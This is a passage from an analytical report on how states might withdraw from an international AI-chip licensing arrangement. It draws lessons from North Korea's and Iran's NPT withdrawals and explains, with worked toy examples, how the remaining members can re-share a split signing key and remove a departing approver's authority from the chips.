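| It was invalid | Never | Renewals continue unless the members suspend the state for breach |

North Korea's reading is weak because Article X of the NPT does not mention suspending a withdrawal notice, and the Vienna Convention only allows a state to revoke one. If the 1993 suspension amounted to a revocation, North Korea had to give a new notice of a full three months.

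The remaining question is whether the 2003 declaration could serve as a new notice. It gave reasons, and the Security Council received it. Anyone who thinks North Korea is still a party must therefore argue either that its reasons did not meet the requirements of Article X or that a state cannot leave to escape a finding of non-compliance. The treaty's text does not clearly set either limit. North Korea's membership probably ended on 10 April 2003, the day after the Council met to discuss the withdrawal.

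No UN body has formally accepted or rejected North Korea's withdrawal. Finke writes that the UN does not recognise it, which is right only in the sense that no UN body has formally accepted it. According to the IAEA's fact sheet, the NPT's members, its three depositaries and the Security Council have issued no agreed statement on the matter. The IAEA adds that it cannot decide the question itself because it is not a party to the NPT.

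Resolution 1718 is ambiguous about whether North Korea had left the NPT. In it the Security Council demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal, which makes most sense if the withdrawal had not yet taken effect. It also demanded that North Korea return to the treaty, which makes sense only if it had left. The question matters less because the Council also ordered North Korea to act in accordance with the duties of an NPT party, and that order binds North Korea as a member of the UN, whether or not it still belongs to the NPT.

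Other bodies have been just as careful about North Korea's status. In 2003, at the first NPT meeting after North Korea announced its withdrawal, the chairman kept the country's nameplate himself so that delegates would not have to debate whether it was still a party. As late as September 2020, the IAEA's General Conference adopted a resolution on carrying out the NPT safeguards agreement with North Korea, although the agency had had no inspectors there since April 2009.

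This vagueness let states that disagreed about the law vote together for sanctions, and it left North Korea a way to return without joining again. The signers of chip licences could not leave the question open.

### Iran's bills and the IAEA referral

Iran has been a party to the NPT since 1970. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

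During that second war, Iranian legislators introduced a bill to leave the NPT. They submitted it under a "triple-urgency" procedure meant to speed it through parliament, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. The bill would also repeal the law that put the 2015 nuclear deal into effect and endorse new partnerships with friendly countries on peaceful nuclear technology. Ebrahim Rezaei, the spokesman for the parliament's national security committee, argued that the NPT had neither protected Iran from attack nor benefited it. He said Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons had not changed.

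On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's 35-member Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, 8 abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The Board had put off this step three times since its June 2025 finding, according to ABP Live's opinion article *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). Russia and China can veto any sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

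The referral gave the campaign to leave a new argument. Later in September, 130 of the parliament's 290 members signed a statement calling for withdrawal "in the shortest possible time", according to Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*. They gave four reasons:

- International bodies had failed to protect Iran's nuclear facilities.
- Attackers had bombed and sabotaged those facilities and killed Iranian scientists.
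- Iran had not received the peaceful nuclear benefits that the treaty promises.
- Others had misused IAEA inspections for espionage and political pressure.

The signatories cited Article X and argued that the continuing attacks and threats were the extraordinary events it requires. They have a better case on this point than North Korea had, because bombing safeguarded nuclear sites is plainly related to the subject of the treaty, while a military exercise is related only on a generous reading. Their claim that Iran has complied extensively is much weaker, given the Board's finding of June 2025.

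The government has been more cautious than the parliament. On 4 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, whether the ministry meant to use the bill as diplomatic leverage against the IAEA. He replied that the debate was very serious and that Iran was a member for now, according to the Persian service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called for a review of the country's defence doctrine and its NPT membership, the Russian newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* reported.

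The secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said that Iran might leave the NPT if military action against it resumed, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. On 23 November, Baghaei said that Iran had still not decided whether to leave. The same day, Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said that bills were ready and that parliament would pass one quickly once the state had made the decision, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. It seems, then, that the leadership would make the decision and parliament would put it into law.

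In late November, Iran's ambassador to Pakistan repeated that no decision had been made about leaving, according to Tehran Times' *Iran-US message exchanges continue through Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says*. Iran therefore entered December as a full member and had not given notice. If it gave notice in December, its duties would continue until March 2027.

Iran is still a member of the treaty, but inspectors already cannot fully inspect it. It has not let them return to the bombed sites. Before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site and does not know what happened to the rest.

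### What a paused notice would do to shared keys

North Korea's 1993 suspension of its withdrawal lasted nine years and seven months. In a chip arrangement with a three-month update lifetime, the signers would have had to renew the ruleset about 38 times over that period, each time with a member that could leave on a day's notice. A day is too little time to re-share a key, let alone to get changes onto every chip.

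The pause also gave North Korea a kind of partial membership. It was still a party when it wanted to be one, but claimed a special status whenever inspectors asked for full access. A state that had paused its withdrawal from a key arrangement could similarly collect operating licences as a member while refusing factory inspections or audits on the ground that it was halfway out.

A clause that forbids a state to pause its withdrawal might not hold. In June 1993 the United States had to choose between accepting a suspension that Article X does not provide for and letting North Korea withdraw the next morning, and it accepted the suspension. Other governments in that position would probably do the same, whatever their treaty allowed. The remaining holders would be safer if they had finished preparing the new shares well before the last day, so that they could insist that the state either fully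 revoke its withdrawal or leave.

### Violations before the exit

North Korea gave notice of its withdrawal largely because inspectors were close to finding out what it had done. A state that had secretly trained a model beyond the agreed limit would likely leave for the same reason. The Security Council affirmed in Resolution 1887 of 2009 that a state remains responsible for breaches of the NPT committed before it withdrew. But this responsibility has little effect if nobody can prove the breach, and North Korea destroyed the best evidence when it unloaded the reactor.

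For AI chips, the equivalent of the fuel rods is the record of what each chip has computed. If that record exists only inside the data centre, the departing state can erase it. Each guarantee processor could regularly send the other members a signed digital fingerprint of its records, a short number that reveals nothing about the contents but no longer matches if anyone alters them. The other members could then detect tampering, but they could not read a record that the state had destroyed or refused to hand over.

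Sending the full records abroad would close this gap, but states would resist it for the reason Iran's lawmakers give. They claim that accepting maximum supervision only helped enemies identify and target their country's assets. Whether or not that is true of the IAEA, a government could easily believe it of a system that reports on its most advanced data centres to its main rivals.

### When the inspectors go

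Inspections ended in North Korea ten days before it announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and they have partly stopped in Iran, which has not withdrawn. Safeguards agreements last as long as a state belongs to the NPT, so shutting inspectors out is illegal before a state leaves and legal afterwards. In both cases, inspectors can't see what the state is doing.

Operating licences offer a way around this problem that the IAEA has never had. The signers could make each renewal depend on a recent inspection instead of on membership. Under that rule, North Korea's expulsion of the inspectors would have started the countdown to a shutdown, whether or not one day's notice of withdrawal was enough. With monthly licences, chips whose inspectors left on 31 December would stop by the end of January.

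Iran's case shows the difficulty with a rule that switches off a state's chips automatically when inspectors lose access. Inspectors lost access to Iran's main enrichment plants after other countries had bombed them, and its ambassador to the IAEA says that Iran will cooperate only as far as "circumstances and safety permit". If one member of a chip arrangement attacked another's data centres and the inspectors left for their own safety, the rule would switch off the victim's surviving chips. The drafters could make an exception for armed attack, but then someone would have to judge when it applied, and a state that wanted to hide something would have a reason to claim it.

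### Threats to leave

North Korea gained a good deal from its suspended withdrawal, including years of fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. In January 2003 it tried the same approach again. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNET Week in Review 10 January, 2003* (2003) noted that North Korea said it might reverse its decision if the United States resumed the oil shipments. Iranian officials are using the threat of withdrawal differently. Mohsen Rezaei's statement is meant to deter an attack, and Iran loses nothing by repeating it, because the withdrawal period does not begin until a state gives notice.

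Even a perfect notice clause would therefore not reduce the pressure a state can exert by threatening to leave. In a chip arrangement, the strength of that pressure depends on what the state could do after leaving. If its chips would soon stop working, leaving would mostly harm the state itself. The threat becomes serious if the state has a large stock of uncontrolled chips or can make its own. An approver would hardly need the threat, since it already has a veto.

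The other members could not rely on the Security Council either. The Council took 45 months to impose sanctions on North Korea, and did so only after a nuclear test, while vetoes will probably protect Iran. This problem would be most severe in an arrangement built around the United States and China, since each could veto any measure against itself. Members can refuse to renew a licence without a Council vote, which is an advantage of shared keys over the NPT. That advantage disappears if one approver's signature is enough for a licence, because the departing state or an ally could then sign.

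### Why Yongbyon is a poor model for a data centre

North Korea could run its Yongbyon reactor without anyone else's authorization. It had built the reactor in the phase of its programme that the IAEA calls indigenous, and had built its own plants for processing ore and making fuel rods. The reactor ran on natural uranium, so the country did not need to enrich its fuel. The IAEA's seals only showed whether someone had tampered with the equipment. After breaking them in December 2002, North Korea told the agency that it would restart the reactor within one or two months.

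The other states could withhold from North Korea only things it did not yet have or could do without, such as oil and components for its unfinished reactors. The signers of operating licences would be withholding something the departing state was already using. That state's position would be very like North Korea's in 2003 only if it could defeat the guarantee processors.

The IAEA worries about Iran's missing uranium because it stays usable wherever it is. By contrast, a governed chip moved to a secret site still needs its next licence, so the signers can stop it without finding it by refusing that licence. But they have to know which licences to refuse, and a state might try to pass off the hidden chips as part of another member's stock.

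Models trained on the chips are much more like plutonium than the chips are. A state that trained a powerful model while it was a member, legally or not, would keep the model after every governed chip in the country had stopped working. Running a model generally takes far fewer chips than training it, so a modest number of uncontrolled chips might be enough to run it.

North Korea's exit also left every other country's reactors running as before. If a state whose approval the chips require left a key-sharing arrangement, its veto could stop the remaining members' data centres, unless they could first remove its authority from the chips. That threat would be a reason to give in that no NPT member has had.

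## Replacing the departing state's key share

A state that leaves an arrangement with a split governance key can keep a copy of its key share, even after handing the share back. The remaining holders can deal with this by re-sharing the key, which gives them new shares that do not combine with the old ones. The chips need no change because the public key they use to check signatures stays the same.

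Cryptographers have worked on how to replace key shares since the 1990s, and the mathematics is simple enough to do by hand. The weak point is that the remaining holders must delete their old shares, and none of them can prove that it has done so. The applications to chips below are derived from the general method.

### How to split a key

Adi Shamir published the standard way of splitting a key in 1979. It works because two points determine a straight line. A dealer draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each holder one point on the line. Any two holders can join their points and see where the line crosses the axis. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

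The arithmetic wraps round at a prime number, as a clock wraps round at 12. Suppose the prime is 17, so that 17 counts as 0 and 18 as 1. The secret is 5, and the dealer picks the line 5 + 3*x*. Holders 1, 2 and 3 receive its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Holders 1 and 2 can recover the secret from their values. The line rises by 3 from 8 to 11, so at *x* = 0 its value is 8 − 3 = 5. Real keys work the same way with primes of more than 70 digits.

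Holders 1 and 2 can get the same answer with a weighted sum, 2 × 8 − 1 × 11 = 5. The weights depend only on which holders take part. Holder *i*'s weight is the product of *j*/(*j* − *i*) over every other participating holder *j*. Holder 1's weight is therefore 2/(2 − 1) = 2, and holder 2's is 1/(1 − 2) = −1.

For a threshold *t* above two, the dealer replaces the line with the curve

*f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₜ₋₁*x*ᵗ⁻¹

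where *k* is the key and the other coefficients are random. It takes *t* points to determine such a curve. With only *t* − 1 points, every possible key is still equally likely, as Sharma and Srivastava (2026), in *PIVOT*, prove. A state with four shares of a 5-of-9 key therefore gains nothing from having a faster computer.

### Re-sharing without the leaver

Suppose holder 3 leaves and the others admit a new state as holder 4. The threshold is two, so holders 1 and 2 can together carry out the replacement, and holder 3 cannot stop them.

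Holder 1 treats its share, 8, as a secret and splits it using a random line, 8 + 4*x*. Holder 2 does the same with its share, 11, using the line 11 + 6*x*. Each then privately sends one point on its line to each member of the new group, holders 1, 2 and 4. Holders 1 and 2 belong to both the old group and the new one.

| | Piece for holder 1 | Piece for holder 2 | Piece for holder 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
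| Holder 1 splits 8 with 8 + 4*x* | 12 | 16 | 7 |
| Holder 2 splits 11 with 11 + 6*x* | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| New share: 2 × first row − second row | 7 | 9 | 13 |

Each new holder applies the same weights as before, doubling the piece from holder 1 and subtracting the piece from holder 2. The new shares are 7, 9 and 13. They lie on the line 5 + 2*x* because the weights that turn 8 and 11 into 5 also combine the two holders' lines: 2(8 + 4*x*) − (11 + 6*x*) = 5 + 2*x*.

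The secret is still 5, and nobody computed it during the procedure. Each old holder knew one row of the table, and each new holder learned one column. *Monadring* (2024), a paper on blockchain validators, presents the procedure the same way. Holder 4 received 7 and 1, but it cannot work out holder 1's old share from the 7 because it does not know the slope of holder 1's line.

The holders can change the threshold at the same time by splitting their shares with curves of a different degree. They must agree beforehand on who will split their shares. The weights 2 and −1 are for holders 1 and 2, so if one of them dropped out halfway, another pair would have to start again with different weights.

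### Proofs that the pieces are genuine

A member that sympathised with the departing state could try to sabotage the re-sharing. If holder 2 split the number 12 instead of its real share, the new shares would be consistent with each other but would produce the wrong secret, 2 × 8 − 12 = 4. Chips would reject every signature made with the new shares. If the others had already deleted their old shares, the real key would be lost.

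The holders therefore publish proofs with the pieces. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes a simple method devised by Paul Feldman. A holder raises a fixed base to each number that defines its line, divides the result by a large prime, and publishes the remainder. Anyone can compute the remainder from the number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the remainder.

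A toy version uses the base 64 and remainders after division by 103, where the powers of 64 repeat every 17 steps. The public key for the secret 5 is 64⁵ = 93. Holder 1 publishes 64⁸ = 13 and 64⁴ = 61 for its line 8 + 4*x*. When holder 4 receives the piece 7, it computes 64⁷ = 34 and finds that 13 × 61⁴ also equals 34, so the piece lies on the line that holder 1 committed to.

The other holders must still check that holder 1 started from its real share. The old line was 5 + 3*x*, and the disguised values of 5 and 3, which are 93 and 64³ = 9, have been public since the key was made. Multiplying them gives the disguised value of the line at *x* = 1, which is 93 × 9 = 13. Holder 1 published 13, so it must have split the right number. The same check would have exposed holder 2's false 12. Anyone, including an outside inspector, can also confirm that the new line still leads to the public key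 93 without learning any share.

These checks protect the pieces only if the pieces reach the right holders in secret. Herzberg and colleagues point out that an attacker who learns a server's communication key can impersonate that server for as long as the key lasts, so they also renew those keys regularly. A departing state that had broken into another member's channel could read the pieces sent to that member and compute the member's new share. The remaining holders should therefore replace their communication keys before they re-share.

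### What the old share can still do

After the re-sharing, the departing state still has its old share, 14. Suppose it steals holder 1's new share, 7, and combines the two. The line through (1, 7) and (3, 14) crosses the vertical axis at 12, which is the wrong secret. Using holder 2's new share instead would give 16, and using holder 4's would give 0. Shares from before and after a re-sharing lie on different lines, so combining them reveals nothing about the key.

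But if holder 1 kept a copy of its *old* share, 8, the departing state can combine it with 14. The line through (1, 8) and (3, 14) crosses the vertical axis at 5, the real secret. The state would then have the whole private key and could sign rulesets and operating licences alone. The chips would accept these signatures because the chips' public key has not changed, and nobody could tell them from genuine ones.

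Deleting the other old shares makes the departing state's share useless. Herzberg and colleagues write that old shares "should be safely erased". Sharma and Srivastava assume secure erasure and state that no scheme of this kind is safe without it.

No cryptographic proof can replace the assumption that holders delete their old shares. A holder can prove that it split the right number, because that is something it did, but it cannot prove that no copy of its old share exists. A share of 32 bytes fits on a slip of paper. An inspector can watch officials wipe the device that held the old share, but cannot rule out a copy made years earlier.

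Members could reduce the risk by generating and storing each share inside a sealed device that never reveals it, and letting other members examine the design. They would then rely on tamper-resistant hardware held by a state that may want to defeat it, as they do with the guarantee processors.

A remaining holder may also keep its old share. It may expect to leave one day or want insurance in case the others turn against it, or it may have forgotten about a backup.

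If the holders delete their old shares before everyone has a working new one, a failure in between could destroy the key. The refresh protocol in Sharma and Srivastava handles this by separating preparation from activation. The holders check the new shares and announce that they are ready, but they keep using the old shares, and delete none of them, until at least *t* holders have committed to the change.

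During a notice period, the remaining holders can prepare new shares while the departing state is still a member with a right to sign, then activate them on the day its withdrawal takes effect. They would be wise to sign a test message with the new shares before they delete the old ones.

### How many uncooperative states an arrangement can lose

Suppose that *d* states leave a *t*-of-*n* arrangement together and none of them cooperates. The leavers must not have enough shares to sign by themselves, so *d* can be at most *t* − 1. The states that stay must have enough shares to sign and re-share, so *d* can be at most *n* − *t*. The arrangement therefore survives if

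*d* ≤ min(*t* − 1, *n* − *t*).

| Arrangement | *t* − 1 | *n* − *t* | Uncooperative leavers it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-9 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 5-of-9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7-of-9 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 3-of-3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With nine holders, a threshold of five works best. A threshold of seven would make forgery harder, but three departures would then leave six holders, who could neither sign nor re-share. A threshold of five also fits the limit set by Herzberg and colleagues, who allow fewer than half of the holders to be hostile in any period. Sharma and Srivastava require at least 2*t* holders, where *t* is the threshold, to expel misbehaving servers, which would rule out 5-of-9. But 2*t* − 1 holders are enough, since removing *t* − 1 of them still leaves *t*.

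Some schemes keep a key secret even when most holders are dishonest. *Communication-Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups with Dishonest Majorities* (Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux, 2019) describes one that also lets members join and leave. The *n* − *t* limit still applies to every scheme, because signing takes at least *t* shares.

A 3-of-3 key, which would give each of three major powers a veto, therefore cannot survive a single exit.

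The formula assumes that every state that stays is honest. If a remaining holder keeps its old share, or a thief steals it, that share counts towards the *t* − 1 limit just as a leaver's does. In a 5-of-9 arrangement, a single leaver could rebuild the key by combining its share with four old shares that were not deleted. Holders who stay but refuse to help with the re-sharing count towards the *n* − *t* limit. A state that does both counts towards both limits, so a 5-of-9 arrangement can withstand four hostile states in total, whether they leave or stay.

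The count of leavers also covers the whole life of the key. Suppose nine states receive shares in 2030, any five of which can rebuild the key. One state leaves that year, and the other eight re-share. Over the next decade four more leave, and all five former members have secretly kept their 2030 shares. Together they can rebuild the key, even though the remaining holders re-shared correctly after every exit. The formula gives the number of leavers an arrangement can survive at one moment, but the arrangement's long-term safety depends on whether members deleted their old shares years before they thought of leaving.

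Raising the threshold has the same weakness. If the members of a 5-of-9 arrangement re-share as 7-of-9, any five who kept their old shares can still sign.

If a departing state published its share, the threshold would in effect fall by one until the others re-shared the key. *An Efficient Method for Realizing Contractions of Access Structures in Cloud Storage* (Feng and Zhang, 2023) studies this effect as a useful feature. In its setting, an organisation closes some of its storage servers and passes their shares to the others, so that fewer servers can recover the data. Members of a key arrangement would not want the threshold to fall, and the remedy is to re-share quickly.

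### From share refresh to re-sharing

The deletion problem goes back to the first work on the subject, because the early schemes were designed against a different danger. Herzberg and colleagues were worried about a thief who breaks into one holder after another over several years. Replacing the key now and then would defend against this, but they note that some keys, such as signature keys, cannot always be replaced. A governance key is also hard to replace, because its public half is built into every chip.

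Their answer was to refresh the shares and keep the key. Each holder picks a random curve that is zero at *x* = 0 and sends each other holder a different point on it. Each holder then adds the points it receives to its own share. The key does not change because the added curves are all zero at *x* = 0. In the example, adding the line 16*x* to 5 + 3*x* gives 5 + 19*x*, which is 5 + 2*x* when numbers wrap round at 17. Holders 1 and 2 add 16 and 15 to their shares and get 7 and 9, as before.

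Herzberg and colleagues calculate that, for a secret that must last five years, refreshing the shares weekly cuts the time a thief has to collect enough of them from five years to one week. In a chip arrangement, the holders could refresh whenever they sign a new ruleset, perhaps every three months. Removing a member would then be a small change to a practised routine, since the holders would only need to stop sending points to the departing state.

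A refresh renews the shares of an existing group, but does not by itself bring in a newcomer or change the threshold. Yvo Desmedt and Sushil Jajodia showed in 1997 how to redistribute shares to a different group with a different threshold. In 2002 Theodore Wong, Chenxi Wang and Jeannette Wing added checks that let new holders detect false pieces. Later work treats redistribution as a standard operation. *Accountable Fine-grained Blockchain Rewriting in the Permissionless Setting* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes schemes with three operations, which are share, redistribute and open.

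Interest in the subject grew with blockchains, where the computers that jointly guard a key often join and leave. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) explains why a departing computer should not simply hand its share to its successor. In its example, any three of five shares are enough to recover the key, and an attacker can break into two members of the old group and two of the new. If the attacker breaks into old members 1 and 2, then the successors of members 2 and 3, it has three different shares and therefore the key. A treaty that required each departing state to pass its share to a replacement would have the same flaw.

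In *CHURP*, Maram, Zhang and colleagues (2019) designed a protocol for handing a shared key from one group of holders to another. During the handover, an attacker who controls up to *t* − 1 holders in each group may have 2(*t* − 1) shares in all, which is usually enough to recover the key. The protocol therefore switches to a temporary sharing that takes 2*t* − 1 shares to open, and switches back after the handover. For a 5-of-9 key, the temporary sharing would take all nine shares.

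CHURP's developers found that, for large groups, their protocol sent at least 1,000 times less data between the holders than the best earlier scheme of its kind. CHURP's *The irony of decentralization* defines "large" as more than 65 members. The developers warn on the CHURP code page that the software is an academic prototype not meant for deployment.

The most recent version is the committee re-sharing protocol that Sharma and Srivastava published in August 2026. They built it for a service that uses a secret key to answer queries it cannot see, but the re-sharing follows the same steps as the example above. Each old holder multiplies its share by its weight, splits the result and proves that it started from its certified share. They give formulas for the protocol's overhead but no measurements. By their formulas, if five holders of a 5-of-9 key re-shared it to nine holders, they would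 publish 25 disguised numbers and five proofs and send 45 private pieces. The new holders would add nine signatures.

Nine states could exchange that much data in seconds, and even the older, less efficient schemes would need few resources for so small a group. Maram and colleagues' scheme needs the network between holders to be reliable for only a few minutes at each handover. The states would take longer to agree that one of them has left, who replaces it and what the new threshold should be.

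The protocols' resistance to hostile governments is less certain. Sharma and Srivastava prove their scheme secure only against participants who follow the instructions while trying to learn what they can. A state trying to sabotage a re-sharing would not follow them. Maram and colleagues prove their scheme secure against participants who deviate in any way, provided fewer than half of each group does so. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel also found attacks on published schemes for renewing shares and modified the schemes to resist them. Members would need to choose a protocol, have rivals examine it, and rehearse it long before any state gave notice of leaving.

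Signature schemes that resist quantum computers complicate the choice. Chips may stay in use for years, and a large quantum computer could work back from Feldman's disguised values to the numbers they hide. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) covers a signature standard designed to withstand such machines, and includes a refresh that adds shares of zero, as Herzberg and colleagues did. The paper describes old shares as useless after a refresh, but again this is true only while fewer than *t* shares from the same period survive.

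### When the members need a new key

Instead of re-sharing the old governance key, the members can make a new one without a dealer. Each holder picks a random curve and sends each of the others a different point on it. It then adds the points it receives to the point it kept from its own curve, and the total is its share of the new key. The new key is the sum of the curves' starting values. If three holders started from 6, 9 and 13, the key would be 28, which is 11 when numbers wrap round at 17. Each holder knows only its own starting value, so nobody knows the sum.

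Making a new key is about as easy as re-sharing the old one, but every chip must then be updated to accept the new public key and reject the old one. After that update, old shares are harmless even if nobody deleted them. Re-sharing requires no change to the chips, and it is the better first step for an ordinary exit by one or two states from a 5-of-9 arrangement. It takes effect as soon as the holders delete their old shares, and they can reverse it.

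Re-sharing is not enough in the following cases:

- **Too many old shares are outside the members' control.** If five states leave a 5-of-9 arrangement, they already have the key between them. The same is true if former members and careless remaining holders together have five shares from the same period.
- **Too few holders remain.** If the states that stay have fewer than *t* shares, they cannot re-share. They cannot sign an instruction to replace the key either, so the chips must have some other way to accept a new one.
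- **Someone has rebuilt the key.** A signature that the holders did not make is the clearest sign. New shares of an exposed key protect nothing.
- **The signature method has become unsafe.** Re-sharing keeps the same key and the same mathematics, so it cannot move chips to a scheme that resists quantum computers.
- **The departing state was an approver.** It holds a complete key of its own, and the other members have no shares of it to renew.

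The first case is the hardest to judge, because the members cannot count undeleted shares. They could agree in advance on a rule based on the number of exits, which they can count. A 5-of-9 arrangement might re-share after each exit, but replace the key once three states that held shares in the same period have left. Those three states could then forge a ruleset with just two undeleted shares from the other six holders.

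## Removing the departing state's authority from the chips

Re-sharing cannot remove an approver, because chips will keep requiring its signature until someone changes the list of keys they check. Members of a split-key arrangement must also update the chips when they need a new public key. Either change must reach every governed chip, including those in warehouses and those whose owners would prefer to keep the old rules.

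### Why a leaving approver can block its own removal

In the basic configuration that Aarne and Petrie consider simple and workable, every approver must sign each rule change, and a clock on the device counts down the lifetime of the current ruleset. If the approvers cannot agree on the next update, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend that lifetime.

Suppose that states A, B and C are the approvers and C gives notice that it will leave. A and B want their chips to require two signatures instead of three. Changing that rule requires C's signature, and C has strong reasons to refuse. Once it has left, C no longer has a treaty duty to cooperate.

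The extension rule limits the damage. A and B form a majority, so they can keep extending the current ruleset and running their data centres. But an extension only gives the existing firmware more time, and cannot add restrictions or fix bugs. If C knew of a flaw it had never reported, it could publish the flaw, and A and B could not patch any chips. The danger is greatest in the early years, when the firmware is likely to have the most bugs. Aarne and Petrie would give the first versions lifetimes of perhaps one month so that the approvers could patch them quickly, but a hostile approver would block every patch.

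Aarne and Petrie do not discuss how to remove an approver, and the overview by Petrie and colleagues says only that some key states, or a large majority of all participating states, would sign updates. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the middle part of the study, describes two features that a designer could use to build a removal rule. Different updates could need different amounts of authorisation, and an update could change how chips accept later updates. Someone would still have to decide who may use the rule. The remedies below are derived from these designs and from ordinary practice in software security.

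The members have to install whatever removal rule they choose while every approver is still willing to sign. An ordinary update could add the rule to chips already in use, but the state that later leaves would have to sign that update.

### Four remedies

The most direct remedy is to require fewer signatures for changing the membership than for changing the rules. All three approvers would still have to sign a new ruleset, but any two could delete the third's key. However, A and B could then pass any rule that C opposed by first removing C. Any group large enough to remove the other approvers one by one also controls the rules, so an approver's veto depends on how hard it is to remove that approver.

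Delaying the removal would give C time to protest or retaliate. Chips could accept a removal order at once but apply it only when the notice period ends. The designers could also limit what A and B may do afterwards. Aarne and Petrie discuss building restrictions on future rules into the chips and think most would be hard to specify precisely. They consider a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive, more feasible. A one-year ratchet after each removal would take away the main reason to expel a state unfairly. It would also postpone new restrictions until the year ended, even if new evidence about AI risk justified them sooner.

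Lowering the number of signatures needed to remove a state cannot work with only two approvers. If removal takes both signatures, the departing state can block it, and if it takes one, either state can expel the other at any time. An arrangement between only the United States and China would have this problem, but either state's exit would end the arrangement anyway, leaving only the question of who controls each side's chips.

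Another remedy is for each approver, on joining, to sign an order deleting its own key. The order would take effect only when all the other approvers had signed it too. With only two approvers, each could then delete the other's key at any time, so a neutral custodian would have to hold both orders and release the departing state's order when its withdrawal became legally effective.

These orders would also stop working over time. To prevent owners from reinstalling old firmware, chips should accept only files numbered higher than the last one they installed, and an order signed in 2030 would have too low a number by 2031. The approvers would therefore have to sign new removal orders with every ruleset. If a state refused to sign its next order, the others would have early warning, and the old order would still work until they installed another ruleset.

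A third possibility is to give each approver's key an expiry date inside the chip, perhaps 12 months away, after which the chip drops the key from its list unless it has received a signed renewal. A departing state cannot stop this by refusing to sign, and a chip's owner cannot stop it by disconnecting the chip, because the chip relies on its own clock. If a state may renew its own key, a hostile departing state will keep doing so. If every other approver must agree to a renewal, any one of them can expel a state by not signing. With three approvers, the designers could let either of the other two renew a key, so that it lapses only if both decline. The chips would also need some protection in case a general diplomatic breakdown let every key expire, leaving no valid signer.

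In The Update Framework, an open specification for protecting software updates, the most trusted keys are called root keys. A device accepts a new list of root keys only if enough of the old holders and enough of the new holders have signed it. The old holders' signatures authorize the change, and the new holders' signatures show that their keys work, so a mistake in the list does not lock everyone out. The lists are numbered, and a device that has missed several installs them in order until it reaches the current one.

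This rule is good practice for any change of approvers, but it does not by itself solve the problem of exit. If the threshold for "enough" of the old holders is all of them, the departing state can still refuse.

| Remedy | Can the leaver block it? | Who could misuse it | With two approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer signatures for removal | No | Any group large enough to remove a member | Either can expel the other, or neither can |
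| Removal order signed on joining | Not after signing the order | The states or custodian holding the orders | Needs a neutral custodian |
| Keys that expire | Only if it can renew its own key | The states that sign renewals | Either can expel the other by silence |
| Old and new holders both sign | Yes, if all old holders must sign | Depends on the threshold | The leaver can block it |

With three or more approvers, it is probably best to let the others remove one by unanimous agreement, with a delay as long as the notice period and signatures from both the old and new lists of approvers. Expiry dates would be a sensible backup for chips that never receive the removal order. Major powers might still refuse to join, because each would have to accept that the others could one day remove it.

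### Obstruction during the notice period

A removal rule does not protect the arrangement until the rule takes effect. Under MIRI's draft, a state that gives notice would remain a full member for 12 months, and it could use that time to obstruct the other members or prepare its own chips for use outside the arrangement.

The departing state could stop signing and demand concessions in return for its signature. The extension rule is Aarne and Petrie's answer to this, but the members must choose how many signatures an extension needs. If it needs *e* of the *n* approvers, any *e* of them can extend the old rules, and any *n* − *e* + 1 can block an extension and let every chip lock. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so making blocking harder makes a private extension easier.

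With three approvers and *e* = 1, any one state can keep the old rules in force, but stopping the chips takes all three. With *e* = 3, any one state can stop the chips, but keeping the old rules in force takes all three. Only a majority rule, *e* = 2, prevents a departing state from doing either alone. Aarne and Petrie point out that two of the three states could still collude and hold the system hostage to make demands of the third. They add that some people might welcome this leverage if it forced states to share the benefits of AI fairly or accept more safety.

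They also consider accepting the veto in full, on the ground that all major stakeholders should have to consent to further AI development. One state's exit would then halt frontier research on governed chips everywhere, while chips that serve finished models could keep running under a baseline ruleset. A member that cared more about AI risk than about its own AI industry might leave to bring about that halt.

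A leaver could also sign in secret. Suppose all three approvers agree on a stricter ruleset, and C then privately signs an extension of the old one for some of its data centres. If one signature is enough, the chips there will keep running under the old rules, because they have no way of knowing that a newer ruleset exists. Aarne and Petrie offer three counters, which members could combine:

- The chips could require a larger fraction of approvers for an extension.
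- Each chip could report which firmware it is running and refuse to go back to an earlier version. A state could still claim that some chips were lost in transit and move them to a secret site.
- Each approver could keep its private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers or time-stamps everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this to further research.

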